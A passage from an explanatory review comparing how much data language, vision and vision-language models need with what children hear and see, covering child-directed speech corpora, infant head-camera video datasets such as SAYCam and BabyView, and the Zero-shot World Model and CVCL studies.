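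Zorro, a test similar to BLiMP, measures grammar using only words common in speech to children. The larger GPT-2 model averaged 55 percent on Zorro when trained on a single family's data and reached 67 percent when trained on data from all the families. Its judgments of which words have similar meanings also moved closer to people's, although the correlation rose only from 0.05 to 0.15. On COMPS and EWoK, every model stayed within about one point of 50 percent, regardless of how much data it received.

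Even if every token were a whole word, all 20 transcripts together would contain only about as much speech as an average American child hears in five months, and a five-month-old also knows little about the world. The study shows that grammar starts to improve earlier than world knowledge, but it can't show that a model trained on a full childhood of conversation would still lack that knowledge.

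Feng and colleagues also trained the same models on 10 to 200 million tokens of simple child-adult conversations written by GPT-4. Scores on all four tests rose steadily, by about the same amount each time the data doubled. The researchers suggest that the artificial conversations cover more varied subjects than talk at home does. This is plausible, but the smallest artificial data set was more than three times as large as all the family transcripts together, so the study can't fully separate the effects of variety and size.

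Scores also differed between models trained on different families' data, and the amount of data explained only part of the variation. The larger GPT-2 model scored 58.7 percent on Zorro when trained on 101,000 tokens from one family, but 56.0 percent when trained on 570,000 tokens from another. Mixing data from several families while keeping the total number of tokens fixed did not consistently improve scores.

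Feng and colleagues then looked for features of the transcripts that went with better scores, measuring 175 of them and comparing three statistical methods. The features that came up most often included:

- how strongly neighboring words predict each other
- how much the adults and the child each said
- how varied the grammatical patterns were
- how much the family's language differed from that of other families
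- how many conversations the transcript contained

This broadly agrees with research on children, which has found that varied vocabulary and complex sentences matter as well as the amount of speech. However, it is a weak guide to choosing training data. Several of the features are measures of size, and with 175 features and only 25 data sets, some will match the scores by chance. When the researchers used the features to predict held-out scores, their main method did better than guessing the average in only 4 of 12 combinations of model and test. The differences between families may also be partly noise. In the larger GPT-BERT model, the best grammar score for any single family, 61.8 percent, came from one with fewer than 3,500 tokens, which is too little text to teach much grammar.

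The families had also filled in checklists of the words their children could say, so the researchers could test whether children learned early the words that the models predicted well. The two were somewhat related, but the models' predictions explained when children learned words no better than a count of how often each word occurs. The models may therefore have captured little about word learning beyond frequency.

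### Speech to children as training text

Parents talking to small children use short sentences, repeat themselves and ask a lot of questions. If this makes language easier to learn, a model might need less of this speech than of other text. For *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025), Francesca Padovani and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on 4.3 million words of conversation with children or on the same amount of Wikipedia. Both kinds of model scored 61 percent on the grammar benchmarks BLiMP and Zorro, although Zorro's simple vocabulary should have favored the models trained on conversation.

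On Yang and colleagues' test of rare grammar, by contrast, GPT-2 models trained on text resembling a child's input beat those trained on Wikipedia by 6 to 16 points, depending on the amount of text. This is likely because encyclopedia articles contain few questions and probably never use "wanna". If so, the advantage comes from training on the relevant constructions, and any conversational text might provide it.

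In *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) found direct support for this by studying how models learn verb meanings. They removed information from the training text, either about sentence structure or about which words occur together. This impaired verb learning less in models trained on speech than in models trained on writing, whether the speech was addressed to children or to adults. The advantage that earlier researchers credited to the way parents talk to children may therefore come from spoken language in general.

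For other skills, ordinary writing is at least as good. Charpentier and Samuel trained versions of their 10-million-word model on each of three sources alone and compared them with the final version, which used equal parts of all three. The version trained only on the organizers' collection, which includes conversation with children, scored 0.2 points lower than the final version on BLiMP and 2 points lower on EWoK. The version trained only on educational web pages scored 0.4 and 0.8 points lower. The version trained only on Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-like articles and stories written by a language model, scored 7.1 points lower on BLiMP but only 0.6 lower on EWoK.

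Recent top entries have moved even further from child-like training data. The 2025 winner at 10 million words used no speech to children at all. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Qwenfant*, led the new multilingual track at the time of their submission with a model trained on text that another language model had summarized and translated. They also used a larger model that reads individual characters, and together these changes raised the score 11 points above the baseline. They note other entrants' finding that some child-oriented text lowers scores.

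Bazin and colleagues argue that a realistic model of a child should do better on realistic input. Since these models mostly don't, the researchers infer that children and language models learn in different ways. The inference is reasonable, but a transcript omits most of what might make speech to a child useful. When a parent points at a pond and says "Look, a duck!", the child also sees the duck and the gesture and hears the tone of voice. The transcript gives the model only about four tokens. The experiments show that the words parents choose have no consistent advantage as training text, but they leave open whether children learn more from being talked to than from being read an encyclopedia.

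### Objections to the comparison

GPT-BERT's 86 percent after 100 million words could overstate how close models are to children. Even ten passes over that text come to a billion words, about as many as a person would hear in 20 years of uninterrupted talk. The organizers originally defended unlimited repetition by arguing that people remember what they hear and can keep learning from the memory. Bazin and colleagues object that nobody has justified this as an account of how children learn grammar.

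How much this objection matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. A psychologist who wants a realistic model of a child should probably reject hundreds of identical passes over the same text. But sample efficiency concerns how much data a learner has, not how often it reuses that data. For a forecaster asking whether AI can manage with less text, repetition is a legitimate method, though it requires extra computation.

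The source of the training text is a more serious problem for forecasters. According to Bazin and colleagues, only about 19 percent of the winning GPT-BERT's training text was transcribed speech, and 10 percent was speech to children. Preschool children hear stories, but they rarely hear educational web pages. A third of the text came from Cosmopedia, and the model that wrote it was trained on far more than 100 million words. The same is true of the model that wrote Edman and Fraser's summaries. Strictly, training efficiency should count all the data used to build a model, including the data used to train any model that wrote its training text. This hardly matters for GPT-BERT's grammar score, because the organizers' collection alone worked almost as well. It matters more for world knowledge, where Cosmopedia was the most useful single source.

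The comparison with people is also open to question because the human scores on BLiMP come from adults. Bazin and colleagues reply that children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing roughly 50 million words. But five-year-olds have not taken BLiMP, and many of them would not know some of its words. The format may also favor the models, which only have to rank a correct sentence against an incorrect one, while people can usually tell that a sentence is wrong without seeing the correct version. GPT-BERT also has an advantage over any listener because it can use the words that come after the one it is judging. GPT-2, which can use only the preceding words, scored 75 percent on BLiMP after training on 100 million words.

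### The gap at a given skill

Researchers can now estimate the data gap separately for different skills. The table compares the amount of text models needed with the 34 million words an average American child hears by age five. The figures for common sense come from the pronoun test that Zhang and colleagues used.

| Skill | Text the model needed | Multiple of a five-year-old's input |
|---|---|---|
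| Common grammar, close to adult scores | 100 million words | 3 |
| Learning from examples in a request | 2.5 to 5 billion tokens | 55 to 110 |
| Common sense about pronouns | 1 to 30 billion words | 30 to 900 |
| Everything Llama 3 learned | 15 trillion tokens | 330,000 |

These figures are rough, and only the first comes from a model designed to save data. An equally determined effort might reduce the others. The first would be higher if the model had to match adults exactly or could make only ten passes through its training text. The multiple for rare grammar is unknown because no model in these studies learned to form complex questions from 100 million words or less.

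A single headline ratio is therefore a poor measure of how efficiently models learn any particular skill. For common grammar, the ratio of 330,000 is too high by a factor of about 100,000, because most of Llama 3's text went toward learning other things. On this point, forecasters who call the usual comparison unfair are largely right.

Patel and Sutskever, however, are mainly concerned with reasoning and generalization, where child-sized text has so far produced much weaker results. A five-year-old who watches someone move toys between boxes can usually say which toy is in which box. Models in the 10-million-word track, given a written description of the moves, did no better than chance. The models may lack a good way of learning, or words alone may be a poor way to learn about boxes, since a child has seen many of them and put things inside. Experiments with text alone cannot distinguish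 between these explanations.

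## What vision models learn from infant head cameras

A model trained only on text gets none of a child's visual input, such as the sight of boxes, toys and hands. To supply it, researchers have trained vision models on hundreds of hours of video that psychologists recorded with cameras worn on children's heads. Until recently, these models performed far worse than models trained on ordinary photographs, which suggested that a child's everyday view is poor training material for current methods. In 2026, a new method using the same kind of video produced much better results on some visual skills.

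### What the cameras recorded

*SAYCam* (Sullivan, Mei and colleagues, 2021) describes the older of the two main collections, also called SAYCam. Three children, called Sam, Alice and Asa, wore a small camera on a headband for about two hours a week, starting when they were six to eight months old. Sam and Alice continued until they were about two and a half. Asa's recordings stopped at 24 months because of the COVID-19 pandemic and the birth of a sibling. The recordings total 478 hours, according to *BabyVLM-V2* (2025).

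BabyView is newer and larger than SAYCam. *The BabyView dataset* (Long, Sparks and colleagues, 2024) describes videos from a GoPro camera attached to a child's safety helmet and turned upright, so that one picture can include both an adult's face and whatever the child is holding. SAYCam's narrower vertical view often cut off the child's hands. The paper reports 868 hours from 31 families, with children aged from five months to three years. The project's *Dataset* page lists 894 hours for the first release, 2025.1, and 1,428 for the second, 2025.2. The goal is 4,000 hours, which the project counts as one year of a child's waking life.

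By that standard, Sam's 194 hours are about 2.4 percent of his waking life over the two years of recording. BabyView's 868 hours equal about a fifth of a child's waking year but average only 28 hours per family.

The recorded hours are also not a random sample. BabyView parents choose when to record and can delete any recording, and the collection leaves out situations such as bath time. Most of Asa's video in SAYCam was recorded between 7 and 10 in the morning. All three SAYCam mothers were psychologists, and in 24 of the 31 BabyView families at least one parent had a graduate degree. When a SAYCam child refused to wear the camera, the parents put it down nearby, so some of the video doesn't show the child's view.

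A head camera shows where a child's head is pointing, which is only a rough guide to where the child is looking. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets found in infants* (2025) cites eye-tracking studies in which 80 percent of children's gaze fell within 20 degrees of the center of the picture. A circle of that size covers roughly a sixth of SAYCam's field of view, so the child is usually not looking directly at most of the frame. This probably matters for learning, since *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (2024), which combined head-camera video with eye tracking for 38 toddlers, concluded that following the toddlers' gaze helps a model learn about objects. The camera also has a single lens, unlike the child's two eyes, and does not record what the child touches, tastes or is trying to do.

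### What a standard network learned from one child

Orhan and Lake (2024), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, trained widely used networks on about 200 hours of video from a single child, Sam. Their best method, DINO, trains the network, without labels, to produce the same output for two altered copies of an image, for instance two different crops. To measure what the network had learned, they froze it and, in most tests, used labeled examples to train one simple layer on top to name objects and places or mark out regions of an image.

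They compared the results with the same network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.4 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Averaged over nine tests, the network trained on Sam's video scored 70 percent as high as the one trained on ImageNet. An untrained network scored 19 percent as high, so training on Sam's video closed a little over 60 percent of the gap between the untrained network and the ImageNet one.

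A network trained on a random tenth of ImageNet, some 140,000 photographs, did equally well. Orhan and Lake sampled the video at five frames a second, which gave about 3.5 million frames from Sam. By this measure, one photograph was as useful for training as about 25 frames. Much of the video is repetitive, while ImageNet's photographs show different things in different places. Adding the other two children's video raised the average only from 69.7 to 70.2 percent.

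The child's viewpoint does not seem to be the main problem. Two hundred hours of head-camera video from adults gave 66 percent, slightly less than Sam's. The same amount of short YouTube clips, which are far more varied, gave 75 percent.

The network grouped images into broad kinds such as dogs, vehicles, food and clothing without any labels. But it relied more on the background than the ImageNet network did, and so was worse at recognizing an object in a new setting. Networks trained on small parts of ImageNet had a similar weakness, so the cause may be too few backgrounds in the training data. Orhan and Lake also trained a second kind of model to fill in the missing lower half of a picture. It usually matched an object's color, texture and rough outline but got the finer details wrong.

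Long and colleagues tested whether more video would solve the problem. They trained DINOv2, a successor to DINO, on SAYCam and BabyView together, and it identified 53 percent of ImageNet's test pictures, compared with 78 percent for the same model trained on ImageNet. Doubling the BabyView video left the score at 53 percent, and a much larger collection of adults' head-camera video gave 54 percent. Extending the trend, they estimated that the method would need more than 10 million hours of video, or 2,500 years of waking life, to match people.

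That estimate extends a trend measured on about 1,300 hours by a factor of more than 7,000, so it is stronger evidence that the method had stalled than of how much video the method would need. ImageNet is also an odd test for a model of a toddler. Many of its categories are dog breeds, and Long and colleagues point out that toddlers could not identify all of the categories either. The researchers got better results from the words spoken in the videos. A GPT-2 model trained on BabyView's automatic transcripts scored 63 percent on the grammar test Zorro, about the same as one trained on an equal amount of speech carefully transcribed by hand.

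### How the Zero-shot World Model works

Some of the same researchers then changed the training task. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, train a model to predict how a scene changes over a fraction of a second, and then obtain several visual skills from that one ability. "Zero-shot" means that the model gets no training or examples for the particular skills. Training works as follows:

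1. Software picks two frames from a video, between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds apart, and divides each into 1,024 small squares, called patches.
2. The model receives the whole first frame, but only a random 10 percent of the patches from the second.
3. The model predicts the rest of the second frame, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and the real pixels.

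Suppose a child's hand slides a mug across a table. The first frame shows what the mug looks like. If one visible patch in the second frame shows part of the rim further to the left, the best prediction is that the whole mug has moved left and the table has stayed still. To predict well, the model has to learn which parts of a scene move together. A few patches are enough to show the movement. In a test on YouTube clips, revealing 1 percent of the second frame reduced the error on the hidden parts by 65 percent, and revealing 10 percent reduced it by 90 percent.

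After training, the parameters stay fixed. The researchers make a small change to the model's input, run the model with and without the change, and compare the two predictions. To find where a point has moved, they paint a small white dot on it in the first frame. The dot moves with the object in the model's prediction, so the two predictions differ most at the point's new position. In symbols, where Ψ is the model, f the first frame, f* the same frame with a dot at position x, and m the visible patches of the second frame:

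movement of x = (position where |Ψ(f*, m) − Ψ(f, m)| is largest) − x

The other skills build on this one:

- **Depth.** The researchers replace the two video frames with two pictures taken at the same moment from slightly different positions, like the views from a person's two eyes. Nearby things shift more between the pictures than distant things, so the size of the shift shows which of two points is closer.
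- **An object's outline.** The researchers copy a patch of the object to a new place in the second frame, and the model predicts the scene as if the object had moved there. Everything that moves along with the patch counts as part of the object. They repeat this in eight directions and combine the results. They also keep the corners of the picture fixed, because otherwise the model might predict that the camera had moved.
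- **Simple physics.** The researchers show the model where a hand ends up, and it predicts what happens to the objects the hand was touching.

*Learning visual cognition from children's visual experiences* (Aw, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of this work. Two of its components were trained in advance, and not on BabyView video, so it was unclear how much the model had learned from children's experience. The 2026 model learns only from the video it is given.

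### Results from 868 hours

Aw and colleagues trained the model on 868 hours of BabyView, about three months of waking life at ten hours a day. For comparison, they trained the same design on roughly 7,000 hours of more varied video. They also trained two leading label-free models on BabyView. DINOv3 learns from single images, and V-JEPA2 predicts hidden parts of a video as abstract descriptions instead of pixels. The last column shows the best model trained on labeled examples of each skill. For motion and depth, these models used the same two-picture input.

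| Test | Zero-shot World Model, BabyView | Zero-shot World Model, varied video | DINOv3, BabyView | V-JEPA2, BabyView | Best model trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a point's motion | 61.6 | 71.3 | 34.9 | 21.5 | 62.5 |
| Judging which point is farther | 94.2 | 98.1 | 72.8 | 68.0 | 100 |
| Outlining objects | 49.6 | 52.2 | 48.4 | 37.3 | 62.2 |
| Simple physics | 94 | 98 | not tested | 37 | none available |

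All scores are percentages. The motion score is the share of points that the model placed within a set distance of the right position, averaged over five distances from 1 to 16 pixels. The outline score is the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the total area they cover. The table uses the smaller, 170-million-parameter version of the Zero-shot World Model. The larger version, with 1 billion parameters, scored 65.0 on motion but only 89.3 on depth.

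A model trained only on children's video, without labels, did about as well on motion as specialized systems trained specifically for it. The comparison somewhat favors the new model, because some of the specialized systems are designed to follow a point through a whole video. One of them, CoTracker3, scored 58.0 with two frames but 74.5 with the full video. The new model's advantage over DINOv3 on outlines is doubtful. When Aw and colleagues gave the BabyView-trained DINOv3 sharper pictures, it scored 51.9, higher than either version of their own model trained on BabyView.

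The physics test has 100 pairs of pictures of a hand moving objects on a table. It covers five situations, such as pushing one object into another or removing the support from under something. A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the actual outcome than to the starting picture, so a rough guess in the right direction can pass. A finer measure, used on the larger version of the model, gives 1 for the exact outcome and 0 for predicting no change. That version scored 0.93 when an object just had to move as a whole, but only 0.74 to 0.79 when one object was supporting another.

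In an additional test with only 12 scenes, the model predicted that a heavy object such as a brick would push a light one out of the way, and that a light object would stop against a heavy one. This suggests that the model had learned something about weight from how objects look, although Aw and colleagues treat the result as preliminary.

*Learning Intuitive Physics Requires More Than Visual Data* found that an earlier V-JEPA trained on SAYCam did about as well as leading models, which seems to conflict with V-JEPA2's low physics score, but the two studies used different versions of the model and different tests. V-JEPA2 scored 96 percent on Aw and colleagues' test after its usual training on a much larger collection of video, so it can learn these regularities, but it didn't learn them from 868 hours of video.

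The researchers also compared the models' internal activity with brain recordings from people and macaque monkeys looking at pictures. Replacing V-JEPA2's usual training video with BabyView made it 10.4 percent worse at predicting activity in the higher visual areas. The same change made the Zero-shot World Model about 2 percent worse. When trained on BabyView, the two models predicted this activity almost equally well, and V-JEPA2 trained on its usual video predicted it best. The brain data therefore show that the Zero-shot World Model is less sensitive to the choice of video, but not that it works more like a brain.

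### One child, once through, in order

The 868 hours come from 34 children in many homes, which gives the model more variety than any one child gets. For a stricter test, Aw and colleagues trained it on 132 hours from a single child, recorded between the ages of 9 and 30 months. That is about 13 days of waking time, or 2 percent of what the child saw over those 21 months. The model still became competent at the same range of skills.

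A normal training run draws frames from the whole collection in random order and, with 132 hours of video, goes through it about seven times. Children live through each day once, in order. Networks trained in sequence often lose earlier skills as they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. To see whether this would happen, the researchers trained the model in a single pass, from the child's earliest recordings to the latest. They shuffled ten-second clips only within periods of five minutes, half an hour or a day, the last as a rough imitation of how sleep might reorganize memories. All these versions performed about as well as the one trained in random order.

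So this model can learn from experience in the order a child has it. The result does not show that the order helps, but Indiana University's *ModelVsBaby* project and others have studied whether it does.

The skills also appeared at different times during training on all 868 hours. The model had made 80 percent of its eventual progress on depth after the equivalent of about 4 days of waking experience, on physics after 8, on motion after 17 and on outlines after 66. Aw and colleagues suggest comparing this order with children's development, but warn that the order depends partly on how hard each test is.

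### Which parts of the method matter

The new model differs from earlier ones in how it learns and in how researchers get answers from it. To separate the effects of these differences, Aw and colleagues trained versions that saw equal parts of both frames. They also tried a simpler way of getting answers, which picks the patch in the second picture whose internal description is most similar to the starting patch's. All the models in the table are the same size and learned from the same BabyView video.

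| Visible in training | How researchers get the answer | Motion | Depth | Outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of the first frame, 10% of the second | Change the input and compare | 61.6 | 94.2 | 49.6 |
| All of the first frame, 10% of the second | Match similar patches | 52.6 | 87.2 | 41.7 |
| 10% of each frame | Change the input and compare | 54.2 | 71.8 | 47.9 |
| 10% of each frame | Match similar patches | 34.4 | 69.5 | 37.9 |
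| 55% of each frame | Change the input and compare | 48.2 | 73.8 | 21.3 |
| 55% of each frame | Match similar patches | 12.7 | 54.3 | 16.3 |

The versions that saw 55 percent of each frame did much worse than the standard model, even though they had as many visible patches in total. When much of both frames is visible, a model can fill many gaps from the surrounding patches without working out what moved. Depth results depended mostly on the training task, while outline results depended more on the method used to get the answer than on which of the first two training tasks was used.

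The training task resembles that of an earlier model, SiamMAE, which also predicted a mostly hidden second frame from a complete first one. Aw and colleagues present the method of changing the input and comparing predictions as their main contribution. The second row of the table, the closest to SiamMAE, already shows much better results on motion and depth than DINOv3 and V-JEPA2, so a good part of the improvement was available before they developed that method.

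### What the model does not do

The Zero-shot World Model can outline a cup, judge how far away it is and predict what happens when a hand pushes it, but it does not learn what anything is called, or even that two different cups are both cups. Studies by Orhan and Lake and by Long and colleagues mostly tested whether models could recognize kinds of objects and scenes, so the new results do not close the gap those studies measured. Aw and colleagues found that V-JEPA2, trained on BabyView and then given labeled examples, identified 53 percent of ImageNet's pictures, the same as the older DINOv2.

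The model also has no memory beyond two frames, so it cannot keep track of a toy after someone covers it with a blanket. During their first year, infants begin to understand that hidden things still exist, a skill called object permanence. Aw and colleagues left this skill out of their physics test because it depends on memory as well as an understanding of how objects behave. When several outcomes are possible, the model predicts a blurred average of them, which would make it hard to use for planning more than a moment ahead.

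A more debatable limit is that researchers designed the procedures for getting answers from the model. The model learned from video that the parts of a mug move together, but the researchers supplied the idea that things that move together are one object, and chose details such as how far to move the patch. Aw and colleagues reply that these procedures are instructions, much like a written request to a chatbot, and contain no examples of correct answers. They add that the simpler matching procedure they used for the other models also needs instructions. They suggest that evolution might have built similar procedures into the brain, since short programs would fit easily into the genome.

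This reply is a convincing defense of the comparison between models, because every model received some help of this kind, but it is less convincing as an account of children. Nobody has shown that infants are born with such procedures, and an infant who had to learn them would need data that the model did not. If infants do inherit them, the experiment supports Knoche's view that much of children's apparent efficiency comes from prior knowledge, and suggests that the useful part of that knowledge could be quite small.

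The experiment includes almost no human scores. Aw and colleagues expected people to score close to the maximum on such everyday tasks, so they used the scores of systems trained with labels instead. But one of those systems places only 62.5 percent of points correctly, so matching it doesn't show that a model sees as well as a child. The one human score they list, 84.5 percent on the depth test, comes from people looking at a single picture, while the model had two. No one has given the same tests to infants and to a model trained on what infants see.

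### Method or data

By a rough comparison, most of the earlier shortfall on motion and depth came from the method rather than the data. On BabyView video, replacing DINOv3 with the Zero-shot World Model raised the motion score by 27 points and the depth score by 21. Training the new model on eight times as much video, which was also more varied, added only another 10 and 4 points. The children's video already contained enough information, but earlier models had either failed to learn it or learned it in a form that researchers could not easily use.

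Data still matter, particularly for larger models. With 1 billion parameters, switching from BabyView to the varied video added 9 points on motion, 7 on depth and 11 on outlines. V-JEPA2's physics score rose from 37 to 96 percent with its usual training data, so a lot of video can make up for a less suitable method. Aw and colleagues similarly argue that scale is enough when data are abundant, but that built-in structure is better when data are limited.

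This is an encouraging example for forecasters who believe that a better method is missing. A university group greatly improved sample efficiency with a fairly simple idea, and training the smaller model took about 11 hours on 32 graphics processors. Knoche expects most such gains to require an enormous amount of computation, but this one did not. The improvement is limited, however, to skills that depend on how things move, where every pair of frames provides a check on the model's prediction.

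Recognizing kinds of objects is different, because the movement of a cup doesn't show that it belongs with cups of other shapes and colors. Several methods trained on infants' video have stalled at about the same level on this task. Children get help from the people around them, who name things as the children look at them. The same recordings contain many of those words, but none of these models received them.

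## What models learn about words from infant head cameras

In a head-camera recording, a parent might say "Do you want the ball?" while a ball is in view. A learner who experienced many such moments could work out what "ball" means, because balls are in view more often than usual when somebody says the word. Psychologists call this cross-situational learning. Several groups have tested whether vision-language models, which train on images or video together with words, can learn this way from recordings of what children see and hear.

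### Sixty-one hours from one child

In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a model called CVCL on 61 hours of SAYCam video from one child, Sam. They paired each utterance with video frames from about the same moment. The network that processed the frames had also learned only from Sam's video.

CVCL is a contrastive model, which means that it learns by telling true pairs from false ones. Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, explain the method. One network turns each frame into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each utterance, so software can calculate how similar any frame is to any utterance. At each training step, the model receives N frames and their N utterances. If vᵢ is the list for frame i and uᵢ the list for its own utterance, the model gives that utterance this probability of being the right one:

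exp(vᵢ·uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ·uⱼ/τ)

The dot stands for similarity, and the sum covers all N utterances. The constant τ is 0.07, so if one utterance is more similar to the frame than another by 0.2, it gets about 17 times the probability. Training adjusts the networks to raise the probability of the right utterance for each frame and the right frame for each utterance. This pulls matching frames and utterances together and pushes the others apart. The word "ball" ends up close to pictures of balls if they appear together often enough, even if many pairs are misleading.

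In the test, the model had to choose which of four pictures from Sam's video matched a word. CVCL was right 61.6 percent of the time across 22 kinds of objects and places, compared with 25 percent for guessing. It did worse, but still better than chance, on photographs of objects it had never seen.

The average hides large differences between words. For *Objects Before Words* (2026), Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues retrained CVCL and tested it on 15 of the categories. The model scored 94 percent on "car", "computer" and "crib", but only 29 on "basket", 26 on "foot" and 23 on "hand", no better than guessing. Silva and colleagues point out that such things are often small, partly hidden or surrounded by clutter.

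Some of the errors may also come from the test itself. CLIP, a contrastive model that OpenAI trained on a vast number of captioned pictures from the web, scored only 66.7 percent on the 22-category test and also did badly on "hand". A frame that shows a hand holding a toy could correctly match either word. On pictures of Sam's own surroundings, a model trained on 61 hours of video scored within about five points of CLIP. This is a striking example of sample efficiency, though it covers only a few very common nouns.

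### The same method with three children

Vong and Lake then used speech-recognition software to transcribe the video of all three SAYCam children, which gave them about seven times as many utterances. They trained separate models on each child's recordings and tested them on 41 kinds of things from that child's video and on new photographs of 60 objects on white backgrounds. To estimate how often speech matched the picture, they used CLIP to score the similarity of each pair and counted those above 0.24.

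| | Sam | Alice | Asa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closely matched pairs | 9,320 | 3,223 | 3,514 |
| Share of all pairs | 7.6% | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| Best score, child's own video | 51% | 43% | 49% |
| Score, new photographs | 36–37% | 30% | 28% |

The method therefore works for more than one child, but the models generalized poorly to new photographs. Those trained on Alice's and Asa's video scored only a few percentage points above the 25 percent expected from guessing, whereas a toddler who knows the word "ball" usually recognizes a ball in somebody else's house.

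Alice's recordings often caught her parents talking to each other about things out of view. Vong and Lake suggest that the number of closely matched pairs determines how well a model learns. The models' ranking on the children's own video fits this, but three children are too few to establish it. Asa's model also came within two points of Sam's despite having little more than a third as many closely matched pairs.

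More video from the same child improved accuracy modestly. With automatic transcripts, a model trained on the original set of Sam's videos scored 56.9 percent on the 22-category test, and one trained on about 3.5 times as much data scored 63.2 percent. A model trained only on videos not used to make the test scored 57.1 percent, so the scores were not simply the result of memorizing particular scenes.

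### What such a model can show about children

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers objected in 2025 that this kind of training differs too much from a child's to support conclusions about children. The differences are considerable. CVCL, like a language model, receives written words instead of sound. It learns from still frames, cannot reach for anything or ask a question, and sees the same material repeatedly. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* that earlier models went through shuffled recordings hundreds of times.

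Jiang and colleagues built BabyCL, a system that goes through SAYCam once, in chronological order, and stores some of the data to replay later. BabyCL still learned which words go with which things, and it closed much of the gap between earlier single-pass methods and ordinary shuffled training. Learning these pairings therefore doesn't require hundreds of shuffled passes, although replay also repeats data.

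The other differences remain, and they limit what a success can prove. If a model learns "crib" from Sam's recordings, the recordings contain enough information to learn it without any built-in knowledge of language. That contradicts the claim that a child's surroundings are too confusing for simple association to work at all, but it doesn't show that Sam learned the word by association. A failure is even harder to interpret, because it may be due to the particular model rather than the recordings.

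### How rarely speech matches what is in view

Most of what people say around a child has little to do with what the child is looking at. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured this in 325 hours of speech from 19 English-speaking families in the BabyView collection. For each utterance, the study used CLIP to compare the words with frames sampled once per second while the person was speaking, and kept the highest similarity score.

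To check the scores, the researchers asked 80 adults to match utterances with frames, choosing from four options. The adults succeeded more often when CLIP's score was higher, and got about half the pairs right at a score of 0.25. This supports the cutoff of 0.24 that Vong and Lake used. By that standard, 12.6 percent of adults' utterances closely matched something in view. The share was around 16 percent in some families and 8 percent in others.

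"There's your green chair" is a typical match, unlike "When we go back to Ohio, you'll see lots of cows." Longer utterances and those with words for concrete things matched more often. Some mistakes by CLIP inflate the figure. CLIP gave a fairly high score to "Should I get you a fork?" in a kitchen with no fork in sight, and it can match a parent's words to the print in a picture book, which a toddler cannot read. But Tan and colleagues counted only frames recorded during the utterance, so they missed things that came into view a moment later.

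Silva and colleagues found that in SAYCam, the object someone mentions is often missing from the paired frame but visible shortly before or after. Their model, BabyMind, follows candidate objects across a few neighboring frames and matches the utterance to the one that fits best. This raised the average score from 70.2 to 72.8 percent. Scores rose for "foot" (from 26 to 39) and "basket" (from 29 to 42) but fell for "ball" (from 86 to 75). Because each model was trained only once, the 2.6-point difference is only weak evidence that timing matters.

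### The same models on four kinds of data

*EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026), a project led by Meta, compared infant video with the material that vision-language models usually train on. To measure how well words and pictures match across a whole collection, the researchers used CLIP to calculate the similarity of each utterance to its own frame. They then shuffled the utterances so that each was paired with a random frame, and calculated the similarities again. The alignment score is how much the two distributions of similarities differ, measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

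Infant video from BabyView scored 0.012, instructional videos 0.193 and captioned photographs 0.916. These scores can be lower than the share of pairs that match. If a tenth of the pairs matched well enough for CLIP to always recognize them, and the rest were no better than random, the score would be about 0.05. So the low score for infant video is compatible with Tan and colleagues' estimate that about one utterance in eight matches the view. With a newer model that also learned from video, infant video scored 0.059 and captioned photographs 0.969, so the contrast isn't specific to CLIP.

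Lin and colleagues then matched the collections roughly for numbers of frames and utterances, and trained the same two kinds of model on each. One was contrastive, like CVCL. The other, based on a design called LLaVA, learned to produce the words that go with a picture. The test had about 3,700 questions on nouns, adjectives and eight kinds of sentence, and used only words from the model's own training data. Random guessing would get about 50 percent right.

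| Training data | Alignment score | Contrastive model | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant head-camera video | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adult head-camera video | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional video | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

Both models learned almost nothing measurable from the infant video but a fair amount from the captions. A version of CLIP trained on far more data from the web scored 78.8 percent. CVCL's better results are consistent with this, because Vong and colleagues tested common nouns with pictures from the same child's home, while Lin and colleagues deliberately included rare words, new pictures and grammar.

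Captioned photographs are also clearer and better framed than a toddler's video, so the difference might have come from the pictures. To test this, the researchers kept the photographs and varied the share with wrong captions. Both models fell to chance when every caption was mismatched, but the contrastive model still scored 61.2 percent when three-quarters were mismatched, well above its score on infant video.

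Lin and colleagues conclude that alignment causes the difference in performance. The experiment shows that alignment matters, but it can't be the only cause. By the same arithmetic, a collection with only a quarter of its captions correct would have an alignment score of at most 0.14. Instructional video has a higher score than that but produced a worse model. The quality of the pictures, or how fully the words describe them, must also matter.

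Learning words didn't improve the models' existing skills, either. Training on pictures and words together often made the vision network worse at recognizing objects, especially with infant video, and it lowered the language scores of both models trained on infant video. So adding the missing speech to a vision model doesn't by itself fix its trouble recognizing objects, although psychologists have suggested that hearing a thing's name helps a child learn what kind of thing it is.

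The researchers have turned the problem into a public competition. Entrants must train their models only on the 863 hours of BabyView video, and Meta's *Leaderboard* compares these models with others trained on captions or web data. On the competition's website, *EgoBabyVLM Challenge* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026), the organizers predict that progress will come from new training methods or model designs, "not new data".

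### Removing the speech that doesn't match

If mismatched speech is the problem, a simple remedy is to remove it. *BabyVLM-V2* did this with SAYCam. It took all the clips with speech for training, about three-fifths of the 478 hours, then dropped very short clips, unreliable transcripts and any clip whose words and video a web-trained model scored as too dissimilar. That left 138 hours. It applied a second filter, based on CLIP, for still images.

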